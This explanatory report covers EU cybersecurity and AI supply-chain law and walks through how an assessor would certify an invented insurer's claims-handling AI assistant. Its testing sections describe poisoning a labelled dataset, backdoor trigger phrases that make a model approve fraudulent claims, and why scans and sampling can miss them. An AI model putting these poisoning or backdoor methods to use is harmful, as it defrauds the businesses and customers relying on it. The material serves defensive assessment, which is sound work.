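The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has given banks and insurers stronger rights since January 2025. Article 30 requires their contracts for important technology services to provide for inspection, advance notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and an orderly exit. Large cloud companies responded with standard contract supplements for financial customers. Most of these customers could not have obtained such terms individually.

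These rules could cause a problem for the software firm if it sold its assistant to a bank. The firm would have to let the bank inspect its work, and the bank would want similar assurances about the language model. If the model maker offered its financial-sector terms only to banks, or charged more for them than the firm could afford, the firm would be promising the bank assurances that it could not get from its own supplier.

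### The proposed Cybersecurity Act 2

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in January and known as the Cybersecurity Act 2, would replace the 2019 law under which the EU creates cybersecurity certification schemes. The Commission acknowledges that progress on those schemes has stalled. Work on one scheme, EUCC, began in 2019, but the EU did not adopt it until 2024. Under the proposal, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would normally have one year to draft a scheme after the Commission requests one.

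The proposal would also let organisations certify their "cyber posture", meaning how well they manage security overall. The European Commission wants this certificate to create a presumption of conformity with NIS2 and other EU laws, so that companies don't have to prove the same thing repeatedly. It intends to request the scheme once the new law is in force. If the law entered into force at the end of 2027, a draft scheme would be ready in 2028 at the earliest.

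The certificate could save a model maker from answering hundreds of slightly different questionnaires, and it would give a small integrator some evidence about a supplier that refuses to let the integrator audit it. But it would have the same limits as LiteLLM's SOC 2 report, and the assessor would have no particular reason to look for a backdoor in one of the model maker's products.

A separate part of the proposal covers what the Commission calls non-technical risks, chiefly interference by foreign governments and dependence on their suppliers. Laboratory tests of a router's resistance to attacks cannot show whether the government of the manufacturer's home country will one day order a malicious update. Judging that risk requires looking at the country's laws, the company's ownership and often secret intelligence. The result may be a ban, which is a political decision that few people would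 want to leave to a laboratory paid by the supplier.

Combining the two questions has already delayed the EU's cloud certification scheme. Work on the scheme began in 2019 but stalled in a dispute over whether the highest level should require protection from foreign law. France supported such requirements, but several other countries and many companies feared that they would exclude American providers. The Commission now expects the scheme to progress because other laws would deal with sovereignty.

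The separation is incomplete, because assessors would be unable to certify 5G products from suppliers that the EU had designated as high-risk, even if the products passed every technical test. A buyer would need to know that a missing certificate might reflect a judgement about the supplier, and that a valid one did not mean anybody had cleared the supplier of foreign influence.

### Objections and the state of the negotiations

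In *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, an association that represents large technology companies, among others, welcomes a framework for non-technical risks but fears that the measures could go too far. It wants the EU to act only where existing rules cannot reduce a clearly identified risk, and only after studying the economic effects and consulting the companies concerned. It also wants decisions to label a supplier high-risk to follow published criteria and timetables.

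These are reasonable requests, since a designation could destroy a company's European business. They also suit DIGITALEUROPE's members by giving them more opportunities to delay a decision. The Commission replies that member states currently handle these risks differently, which leaves some of them more exposed and splits the single market. It promises to assess economic impacts and alternatives before deciding on measures.

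The Commission and DIGITALEUROPE both want certification schemes to remain voluntary and to count as evidence of compliance with other laws. They disagree more about who should write the technical requirements. The Commission wants ENISA to fill gaps where no suitable standard exists, while DIGITALEUROPE worries that ENISA's specifications would compete with harmonised standards and diverge from international ones. The delay in AI standards supports the Commission's position, but a company that sells worldwide would have good reason to dislike a second set of rules.

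China objects to the mechanism itself. In comments submitted in April, its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, called the idea of non-technical risk "highly subjective and arbitrary". The original proposal would have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity concerns, then treat companies with ties to those countries as high-risk and exclude them from critical infrastructure.

EU governments have reportedly dropped that power. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) and Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026) reported the decision on 30 November and 3 December, both relying on the same Politico report. Politico attributes the decision to fear of Chinese economic retaliation. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, has criticised it. Regulators could still ban equipment from individual companies. The Commission's original text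 gives mobile operators at most 36 months to remove a listed supplier's components from key parts of their networks. In early December 2026 the proposal was not yet law, because the Parliament and the governments still had to agree on a final text.

The mechanism mainly concerns sectors such as telecommunications, energy and transport, and equipment makers such as Huawei. Applying it to AI models would raise further difficulties. A Chinese company that hosts a model can change it or read its customers' requests at any time, and a Chinese court or ministry might order it to. If an integrator downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers, the Chinese company can do neither, although the file may already contain a backdoor. A rule based on the supplier's nationality would treat both cases alike. It would also have to specify whether a German company's fine-tuned version of Qwen counts as German.

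### How the US Department of Defense buys AI

The US Department of Defense has far more bargaining power than any small integrator, with a $13.4 billion portfolio for AI and autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year. Even so, its purchasing rules do not consistently tell staff what to demand from AI suppliers, according to Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*

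Lugo and Davis followed two hypothetical programmes, one to buy an AI system and one to buy conventional software, through the planning stage of the department's standard route for software purchases. For each document or decision required of staff, they checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support on matters specific to AI, including the risk from models, datasets and tools made further up the supply chain.

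The rules consistently supported general cybersecurity and development in small steps. They gave weaker guidance, or none, on managing training data, tracing a model's history and deciding when to retrain it. Supplementary documents filled some gaps, but Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that staff may need, and the AI-specific advice is often in those supplements rather than in the forms and plans that staff must complete. A purchasing office could therefore follow the main procedure correctly without ever asking where a model's training data came from.

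They recommend a special branch of the software route for AI, with changes to the existing planning documents. They tested the rules only against an invented case, so their evidence cannot show how often real offices forget to ask, and experienced staff may do better than the rules require. Still, the problem they found does not depend on bargaining power, because even a buyer that could insist on a provenance record will not receive one if nobody puts it in the contract.

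### Small integrators and large model makers

A small integrator may have to accept a large AI company's standard terms even if it knows what to ask for, because negotiating separately with each small customer would cost the company more than many of them pay. These terms commonly limit the supplier's liability and let it change the service. Contracts with larger customers are mostly confidential, so it is hard to know how much better their terms are.

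The AI Act requires the model maker and the small firm to make a written agreement covering the recruitment tool. This gives the firm some leverage, because the model maker also risks a fine if there is no agreement. But the model maker can avoid this duty by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. It could also write a short standard agreement and argue that it provides everything necessary. The firm would then have to complain to an authority about a supplier it depends on, or look for another one.

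Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) warned in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* that the burden of unclear rules might fall disproportionately on public bodies and smaller companies. They were writing about fundamental rights, but security contracts raise a similar problem. A large company can pay lawyers to decide what "necessary information" means, and its interpretation may become the usual one simply because other companies sign contracts that use it.

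The AI Office's voluntary model terms could help if they were specific enough. For example, a clause could require 60 days' notice before a model is withdrawn and a report of any security incident within 24 hours. A small firm could then ask for a recognised standard text instead of terms it had written itself. Suppliers could still refuse, so the terms would work best if large buyers or certification schemes also required them.

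### Trade secrets

Model makers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, because a detailed account of the training data can help competitors and a list of known weaknesses can help attackers. Article 53 of the AI Act protects trade secrets when model makers share documentation. Article 25(5) gives the same protection to a provider whose system a customer has turned into a high-risk one.

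Article 25(5) does not mention paragraph 4, which requires the written agreement with suppliers. Under the Act's preamble, however, those suppliers should help without compromising their trade secrets. A model maker could therefore refuse to disclose its data sources, and the firm could reply that it cannot assess the risk of poisoning without them. The Act has no procedure for settling such a dispute quickly.

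The two companies can sometimes avoid the dispute by sending the confidential material to an assessor, as smart card makers do. Their contract would name the assessor, specify what it may examine, and require it to tell the firm only its conclusions and any restrictions on using the model. The model maker would have to pay for the assessment or pass the cost on to customers, so the arrangement would rarely be worthwhile unless many integrators accepted the same report.

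### Open-source projects without a contracting party

Companies that use open-source software often have no supplier with whom they can sign a contract. The licence usually permits any use and excludes all liability, and the maintainers may be volunteers who do not know that the company relies on their code. Requiring maintainers to give guarantees could make them stop publishing. The Cyber Resilience Act therefore places the duty of care on the manufacturer that uses their code in a commercial product.

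The Act also sets lighter obligations for "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that provide long-term support for software intended for commercial use. Under Article 24, they must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they do not face fines. Article 25 allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes for attesting the security of open-source software. A company that depends on a project could pay for an attestation, which would also benefit every other user.

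This is attractive for widely shared components, but each company has an incentive to wait for another to pay, and the result would go out of date with each new version. The Act also defines software as computer code, which fits a program better than a file of model parameters. It is therefore unclear how far these provisions would help with open-weight models.

### Notice of incidents and model changes

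Most reporting duties in these laws are owed to the authorities. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems must report them to national authorities. Neither duty guarantees that an integrator will hear about a stolen model or a compromised build pipeline. The Cyber Resilience Act does require manufacturers to inform affected users, and NIS2 requires companies to inform customers, where appropriate, about incidents likely to disrupt their service.

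Contracts can fill the gap, but their deadlines need to be compatible. Suppose the software firm promises to notify the retailer within 24 hours of learning about an incident, while its model supplier has 72 hours to notify the firm. The retailer might hear nothing for four days, even though both companies met their deadlines. If the model supplier relied on another supplier with a 72-hour deadline, news of an incident at that supplier could take a week to reach the retailer.

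A company may also have to report the same incident more than once under different EU laws. The Commission has proposed a single website, run by ENISA, where companies could file all these reports. The Council of the European Union announced in October that EU governments had agreed their position on simplifying cyber reporting (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). A single form would save staff time during an attack, but filing it would not by itself inform integrators.

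Legal requirements for notice of ordinary model changes are weaker. Article 53 requires model makers to keep their documentation up to date, but an integrator may not read it until after its assistant has started to behave differently. Some companies voluntarily offer more. In 2025, Anthropic's published policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Many providers also let customers request a dated version of a model, so that an update does not replace it without warning.

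A useful contract would also cover changes to the systems around the model. The provider might keep the same parameters but alter a safety filter or move the service to different chips, and either change could make earlier test results unreliable. The firm could ask for notice of any change that affects behaviour in the provider's own tests. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, since attackers could exploit the flaw during a 60-day notice period.

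### Recognition across sectors and borders

Suppliers would resist certification less if one certificate satisfied many customers. Within the EU, every member state must recognise a certificate issued under a European scheme. More than 30 countries recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates, but usually only up to a fairly basic level of testing or for products evaluated against a jointly written profile. If a German laboratory attacks a smart card with great skill and expensive equipment, other countries may therefore recognise only the basic part of that work.

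Countries have good reasons for such limits. Without limits, they would have to trust foreign laboratories they do not supervise and rely on another government to withdraw a certificate when something went wrong. Some agreements start with simpler products. Singapore, for instance, has mutual recognition agreements with Finland, Germany and South Korea for security labels on consumer devices.

Recognition between sectors requires comparing what each set of rules covers. The July amendment to the AI Act lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for AI in certain regulated products, where the law for those products already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. With these limits, a maker of AI for medical devices could avoid having the same feature assessed twice.

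Two rules can both require security but require different work. A law on lifts may require protection against tampering with the controls but not against poisoned training data. DORA gives a bank the right to inspect a supplier, but the supplier's model may still be untested. A US defence contractor cannot replace its CMMC certificate with an ISO 27001 certificate, although both concern how a company protects information.

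The lack of a shared list of attacks on AI models makes it harder still to recognize test results from abroad. A European assessor could rely on an American laboratory's backdoor tests only if the report stated which version of the model the laboratory tested, which triggers it tried and how much access it had to the model.

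## How third-party AI components would be assessed

EU law requires some suppliers to hand over evidence about their components, but it does not specify how an assessor should examine that evidence. An assessor could work in seven steps: define the scope, list the components, rank them by the harm their failure could cause, check their origin and integrity, test their content and behaviour, decide which suppliers' certificates to accept, and specify which events require a new assessment.

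In an invented example, an insurer wants a certificate for an assistant that handles household claims. The assistant compares each claim with the customer's policy and suggests a payment. It pays claims of up to €500 without human approval. The integrator fine-tuned an open-weight model on a purchased dataset of 200,000 past claims, each labelled valid or invalid. A gateway library with 180 indirect dependencies passes new claims to this model, which runs on a cloud host's servers. When the model is overloaded, the gateway sends claims to another company's hosted model.

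### Drawing the scope

The assessor first lists the guarantees the certificate is meant to provide. For the insurer, these might be that customers cannot see each other's claims and that nobody can get money for an invalid one. A component is in scope if its failure could break either guarantee. All five bought or downloaded components meet that test. The fallback model is in scope even though it may handle only 1% of claims, because it receives customers' data and can approve payments.

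A diagram of the system in normal operation might omit the fallback. The assessor can find it by tracing where data go, including to outside services. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group recommends that an AI bill of materials include a description of these data flows.

The assessor also has to work out whom to ask. Sheh and Geappen distinguish between those who create, collect, store and use data. The company that sold the claims dataset may only have collected it. Customers wrote the claims, and an outsourcing firm may have added the labels. An assessor who questions only the seller may never learn of the outsourcing firm.

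Even identifying the model in a system can be hard. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried to certify the emotion-recognition part of an art installation, a film whose plot changed with the viewer's facial expression. They used a catalogue of assessment questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The installation's extensive public documentation did not disclose the trained model or which emotions it recognised, so the researchers assumed that it was an unmodified model from an open-source toolkit and that it recognised four emotions. That was reasonable for a trial, but a real certificate based on such an assumption could describe a model that the installation never used.

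### Listing the components

The G7 group's minimum list has 50 entries in seven categories, which cover the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The entries for a model include its version, producer, parent model and training methods. They also include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The hash changes if anyone alters even one parameter. The entries for a dataset include its sources, how it was collected and labelled, and the origin of any synthetic data.

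These entries supplement the general ones for software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published with partners from 13 other countries, sets 17 data fields for software of every kind. It calls for indirect dependencies at every level, so the integrator would have to list all 180, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires only top-level dependencies. When somebody discovers a new vulnerability, a company can conclude that it is unaffected only if its list is complete. CISA allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code. A company might take this as permission to omit a file of model parameters, so an assessor of AI systems needs the G7 entries too.

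When information is missing, CISA expects the author to state whether it is unknown or withheld. For the fallback model, the integrator would enter the hash as unknown because it cannot access the file. The provider might know where its training data came from but withhold that information. An assessor can ask for confidential access to withheld information, but information that nobody recorded is probably lost.

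SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, are widely used formats for listing software components. Both are machine-readable and now have fields for AI models. A technical guideline from Germany's BSI (2025) requires at least version 3.0.1 of SPDX or version 1.6 of CycloneDX. A file can follow either format and still contain false statements. The author's signature shows who issued the list and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is accurate or complete.

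A trial at secure research facilities suggests that software can do much of the work of listing components. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, built a tool that records the installed software before an analysis starts, tracks what the program loads while it runs, and adds hashes of the model and the results. It then looks up each component in public vulnerability databases. Across 17 data-analysis projects with 6,520 software components, it matched 181 known vulnerabilities, with a precision of 96.2% and a recall of 91.4%. If those rates apply to the 181, about seven were false matches and the tool missed about 16 others. The misses came mainly from undeclared components and ambiguous version numbers. With the tool, analysts needed 41 minutes for each check instead of 110.

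The researchers also used the lists to rebuild the software at four sites, and 98.7% of it matched. Three of the four sites produced identical copies. These results measure how faithfully someone can reinstall the software, not whether they could retrain the model and get the same parameters.

Radanliev and colleagues ran their trial under controlled conditions, partly by replaying earlier analyses, so the results may be worse in a company whose systems change during the check. Their validation program, as printed in the paper, would accept a list with no signature and none of the added AI fields. Their format also builds on CycloneDX 1.5, which is now too old for BSI's guideline. The trial is good evidence that automatic lists can speed up the search for known vulnerabilities, but it did not test whether they help find a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model.

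### Ranking components by possible harm

The assessor ranks each component by what it can reach and what an attacker who controlled it could do. The gateway handles every claim and holds the key to the hosted model, so it ranks high. A dependency of the gateway should not rank low just because its task is minor. Even one that only formats dates runs inside the same program, so malicious code in it could read the same claims and steal the same key. The integrator can lower the rank of all 180 dependencies by running the gateway in an isolated environment that can connect only to the two models, and by giving it a key with a spending limit.

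The two models rank high because they can approve payments. Suppose an attacker knows a phrase that makes one of them accept any claim, and files 200 claims of €500 before the insurer's monthly check. The insurer would lose €100,000. If the limit for automatic approval were €100 per claim, the same attack would cost it €20,000. A limit in ordinary software is easy to test, and lowering it may reduce the risk more than another month spent searching for backdoors.

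A bill of materials may not contain the information needed for this step. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered a separate entry for how independently a system acts, which would help assessors judge the damage from a compromise, but decided against it. The assessor of the claims assistant would have to find the payment limit elsewhere.

A component's rank depends on how it is used, so a rank given for one use cannot simply be applied to another. Autischer and colleagues rated safety and security as a low risk for the art installation, because a malfunction could not injure anyone or cause great financial damage. The same emotion-recognition model would rank far higher if an insurer used it to judge whether customers were lying.

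*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for custom development where a component's risk is unacceptable. This draft standard is meant to protect the most valuable AI models against the best-equipped states, and few companies could afford most of it. But the claims assistant uses only two models, so the integrator might be able to replace the gateway and its 180 dependencies with a short program of its own. The integrator would then have to find and fix that program's flaws without outside help.

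### Checking origin and integrity

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, supports a tool for signing models. The tool computes a hash for each file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. The signature therefore covers the model's parameters, its settings and its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. The publisher can use its own key or tie the signature to a verified online identity. The assessor recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. The assessor also compares the signer with the expected publisher, because an impostor can validly sign a model under a similar name.

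A valid signature does not show that the signed content is harmless. In the second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, the company's own pipeline signed the malicious release.

The publisher's signature also does not cover the fine-tuned model that the insurer uses, but a provenance record can connect that model to the published one. SLSA, another OpenSSF project, defines three levels for provenance records, which describe how a supplier built a file.

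| SLSA build level | What the supplier provides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how it built the file | Somebody can forge the record, which needs no signature |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build service created and signed | An attacker who compromises the build may be able to reach the signing key |
| 3 | The same from a hardened service, which separates builds from each other and keeps the key away from them | The service faithfully builds harmful source code, or code from the wrong place |

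The integrator could treat fine-tuning as a software build. The build record would then contain the hashes of the original model, the claims dataset and the finished model, along with the training program and its settings. An assessor could confirm that the original model was the one its publisher signed and that the dataset was the one the seller delivered. However, SLSA does not require a complete list of inputs even at level 3. A certification scheme would have to require one, because otherwise the record could omit a second dataset.

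Many of the gateway's dependencies will probably have no such record. PyPI has accepted signed records since 2024 but does not require them. For packages without one, the integrator can pin the exact version and hash, so that its systems reject any file that differs from the one it chose. This does not help if the package was already malicious when the integrator chose it.

The file format should be checked separately. Older model files often use Python's "pickle" format, which can run hidden code when loaded. A safetensors file contains only blocks of numbers and a description of each block, so loading it should not run any code from the file unless the loading program has a flaw. The format does not protect against a backdoor in the numbers, and some models come with separate program files that the user must allow to run. If the open-weight model is available only as a pickle file, the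 integrator can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine. The new file will have a different hash, so the integrator should also record the conversion.

### Hardware attestation for hosted models

The integrator has no file to check for the hosted fallback model. It can only send claims to the provider and trust that the expected model answers. Hardware attestation could replace some of that trust if the provider offers it. In simplified form, it works like this:

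1. The integrator's software sends a random number to the provider's server.
2. A protected part of the server's processor measures the software that the server has loaded. It signs these measurements and the random number with a key from the manufacturer.
3. The integrator's software checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of a version that an assessor has examined.
4. If they match, it sends the claim in encrypted form, so that only the protected environment can read it.

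The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old answer. If the examined software also checks the model's hash before loading the model, the integrator can tell that it is the one the assessor tested. The provider does not have to reveal the parameters, since nobody can work them out from a hash. Attestation could therefore expose an unannounced change of model. It does not make the model safe, and it covers only the connections on which the integrator demands it.

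The method also depends on the chip. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell processors for AI rely on a separate secure environment in the server's main processor. They also note that commercial products do not aim to resist physical attacks, although some customers worry about a provider's employees who have access to the machine. Current products also do not stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to extract data.

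Under the draft, companies would test a sample of AI processors before accepting a delivery, for example by checking whether the processors reject unsigned code. A design fault should appear in the first few chips tested. Tampering with individual chips is harder to catch. If an attacker had altered 1% of the chips in a large delivery, a random sample of 100 would include none of the altered chips 37% of the time.

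### Testing content and behaviour

Suppose a fraudster at the labelling firm marks every claim that mentions a certain repair shop as valid. The model could learn to approve that shop's invoices. An assessor can look for names that predict approval suspiciously well. If the insurer normally approves 70% of claims, a shop with 20 claims has a 0.08% chance of getting all of them approved. But among 5,000 honest shops with 20 claims each, about four would have a perfect record by luck, and others may have one because their customers are honest, so the assessor would have to investigate each suspicious name. A trigger that combined two ordinary phrases would be much harder to spot, because there are far more pairs of phrases to check than single names.

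Reading a sample helps less. If the assessor reads 3,000 of the 200,000 records, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong, up to about 200 of the 200,000 could still be bad, at 95% confidence. The assessor may also miss errors in the sample, because a wrong label on a single claim may not look wrong.

The assessor then tests the fine-tuned model, because its behaviour can't be determined from the original model or the dataset alone. A scan for backdoors is worth running, although scanners have missed some in trials and may miss whole types. The assessor should also run the tests on the cloud host's processors and force the gateway to switch to the fallback model. The assessor can send the same invented claims to both models. If the fallback approves many more of them, a fraudster has a reason to overload the main model.

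Documents cannot replace such tests. In their first trial, Autischer and colleagues relied on documents because the questions in the Fraunhofer catalogue are about documentation and never directly about code. They could not reach a positive result because the documents showed too little robustness testing and contained almost nothing about fairness, and no active development team remained to fill the gaps. The catalogue was thorough but slow to use, partly because some of its questions were nearly the same.

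For the second trial, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the model so that they could test and improve it. The rebuilt version chose the right emotion out of four in about 54% of cases. This seemed acceptable, but its average confidence was only about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. They then trained a larger model on better data, which reached 68.2% accuracy and 78.7% confidence. They concluded that this model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

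The trial supports testing, but its main finding, low confidence, may not apply to the original model, because the rebuilt version had about 1,700 adjustable parameters and the first paper gives about 15,600 for the original. The improved model had a confidence of 78.7% and got only 68.2% of cases right, so it may also be overconfident if the confidence figure is an average over those cases. Autischer and colleagues assessed their own work against targets such as a minimum accuracy of 60%, and accepted 46% for people over 70 because the installation was not mainly for them. Both trials show that a structured assessment can find real weaknesses, but neither assessed security in detail, so they do not show that this catalogue would find an attack.

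### Accepting certificates and reaching a verdict

A supplier's certificate can save the assessor work if it covers something they would otherwise have to investigate. The assessor needs to know who issued it, which version or service it covers, when the examination took place and what it left out. If an entry in a bill of materials records only that the supplier "has ISO 27001", the assessor still lacks all of this information.

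The cloud host's audit report could be good evidence of how the host controls entry to its data centres and manages staff accounts. The assessor can accept those parts and test the integrator's own cloud settings separately. A similar report from the hosted model's provider would not show how the model behaves. For a certified component, a scheme could limit the age of reusable evidence, as the smart card industry does.

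Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous assessment of every supplier against the same criteria, with contracts that pass the requirements down the chain and checks that extend to suppliers' own suppliers (fourth and fifth parties). A large AI company might manage this for its chips, but the integrator could at most ask the dataset's seller to name the labelling firm and describe how it checks the labels. The draft sets requirements but does not report a trial, so it provides no evidence yet of how well such controls work.

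For the invented claims assistant, the results might look like this:

| Part | Evidence sought | Likely gaps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Publisher's signature; safetensors file; record of the fine-tuning; backdoor scan; tests of the finished model | Original training data; backdoors with unknown triggers | Accept this version for payments up to €100, once the dataset is accepted |
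| Bought dataset | Hash; names of the sources and labelling firm; analysis of the labels | The labelling firm's own subcontractors; rare or subtle poisoning | Withhold acceptance until the seller names the firm |
| Gateway and 180 dependencies | Complete list with versions and hashes; build records; search for known vulnerabilities | Dependencies without build records; undiscovered malicious code | Accept in a closed-off environment, with a spending limit on its key |
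| Cloud host | Audit report and its exclusions; test of the integrator's settings | Changes since the audit; the host's own suppliers | Accept the report for buildings and staff access only |
| Hosted fallback model | Dated version; provider's test report; notice of changes; hardware attestation | Parameters and training data; changes to the surrounding service | Reject for automatic payments; certify the assistant with the fallback switched off |

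Under the last verdict, claims will have to wait when the main model is overloaded. The assessor could instead have listed the fallback as something the insurer must trust, but then the certificate would cover a system in which an unexamined part could pay out money. If the insurer later turns the fallback on, the certificate no longer applies.

Components that pass their separate assessments can still be dangerous together, so the assessor must then test the complete assistant with attacks, such as instructions hidden in a claim.

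Software could help combine the evidence. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) proposes an early system for predicting whether an AI system complies with the AI Act. Each supplier fills in a card about its dataset or model, and the integrator fills in one about the whole project. A program then applies if-then rules to all the cards and produces a single prediction. Suppliers can complete their cards at different times, without contacting the integrator. A developer could replace one model with another and see at once whether the prediction changes.

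Marino and colleagues did not evaluate the accuracy of the verdicts or verify what suppliers wrote on the cards. The claims assistant would need one card for the project, one for the dataset and two for the models. If each of the four had an independent 5% chance of containing an important error, the chance that at least one did would be about 19%. Software libraries and cloud hosts also have no separate card, so the assessment could easily miss the gateway. Such a program is better suited to finding missing evidence than to deciding on a certificate. Its rules would also need revision, because the EU has since amended the Act.

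### Changes that force a new assessment

If each of the gateway's 180 dependencies published four updates a year, the integrator would face 720 updates, or about two a day. No assessor could examine each one by hand. The certificate therefore has to state in advance which changes need which response:

- For an ordinary update to a dependency, the integrator's systems check its origin, search for known vulnerabilities and repeat a fixed set of tests. The assessor reviews a sample of the results later.
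- For an urgent security fix, the integrator installs the fix first, and the assessor examines it within an agreed time.
- If the integrator replaces or retrains the model, raises the payment limit or connects a new tool, the assessor repeats the affected tests before customers use the new version.
- If a supplier suffers a break-in or loses its certificate, the assessor decides again whether to accept its component.

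A newly discovered type of attack should also lead to new tests, even if nothing in the assistant has changed.

CISA expects a new bill of materials for every software version, so a program can find the differences between two lists. Hosted services change so often that a stream of new lists could overwhelm both the provider and its customers. CISA suggests that customers could instead retrieve a snapshot automatically when they need one.

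Such continuous evidence would partly answer the objection that a certificate for an AI system is out of date almost immediately. The integrator could send the assessor signed test results, new component lists and attestation reports as they become available. It could also give the model the same 200 test claims every day. If the error rate rose from 5% to 10%, wrong answers would rise from about 10 to about 20 a day, which is unlikely to happen by chance. This test would not detect a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase.

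People also have to act on continuous evidence. Radanliev and colleagues' tool raised 51 critical alerts for 17 projects, or three per project. An attacker who controls the integrator's build pipeline may also control the evidence it produces. The assessor can reduce this risk by running some of the tests on its own machines and storing the records where the integrator cannot delete them.

### Keeping the cost down

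Marino and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate that reviewing the documents for an AI safety component would take one to two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500, or €3,000 a day. At this rate, spending one hour on each of the gateway's 180 dependencies would cost €67,500. If the assessor checked all 180 automatically and spent half a day on each of the 12 most critical, the manual work would cost €18,000. However, a patient attacker could choose one of the other 168, so it is safer to limit what all 180 can access before deciding which to examine manually.

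Even €18,000 may be too much for a small integrator, and it covers the examination of only one library. If 50 integrators shared one report and its cost, each would pay €360, but each would still have to check its own version and settings. If a component has few users, an integrator may find it cheaper to remove the component or do without a certificate. An assistant that only drafts replies for an employee to check may not need a certificate.

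### Examining secret components

If the fallback's provider keeps its test results and training records from the integrator, it could still show them to the assessor in confidence, as chip makers do. The assessor could also send its tests to the provider and receive the results without taking a copy of the model.

Access may be difficult even for a trusted assessor. Under the draft from Thiergart and colleagues, the most valuable models would run in enclosures with no connection to outside networks, and all code would have to be tested and signed before running there. An assessor's backdoor scanner would have to pass that process, and its staff might need vetting. These precautions make sense because an assessor with access to several companies' models would be an attractive target for spies.

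Marino and colleagues mention two ways to confirm claims about a model without giving the customer access to it. A neutral company can run the tests on its own servers and sign the results, as Hugging Face has done for some models. The provider then has to show the model to that company, but not to the customer. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can prove mathematically that a model reached a certain score without showing its parameters to anyone, though such proofs can be slow to compute. Neither method establishes whether the test was a good one, so the assessor should choose the questions, not the provider.
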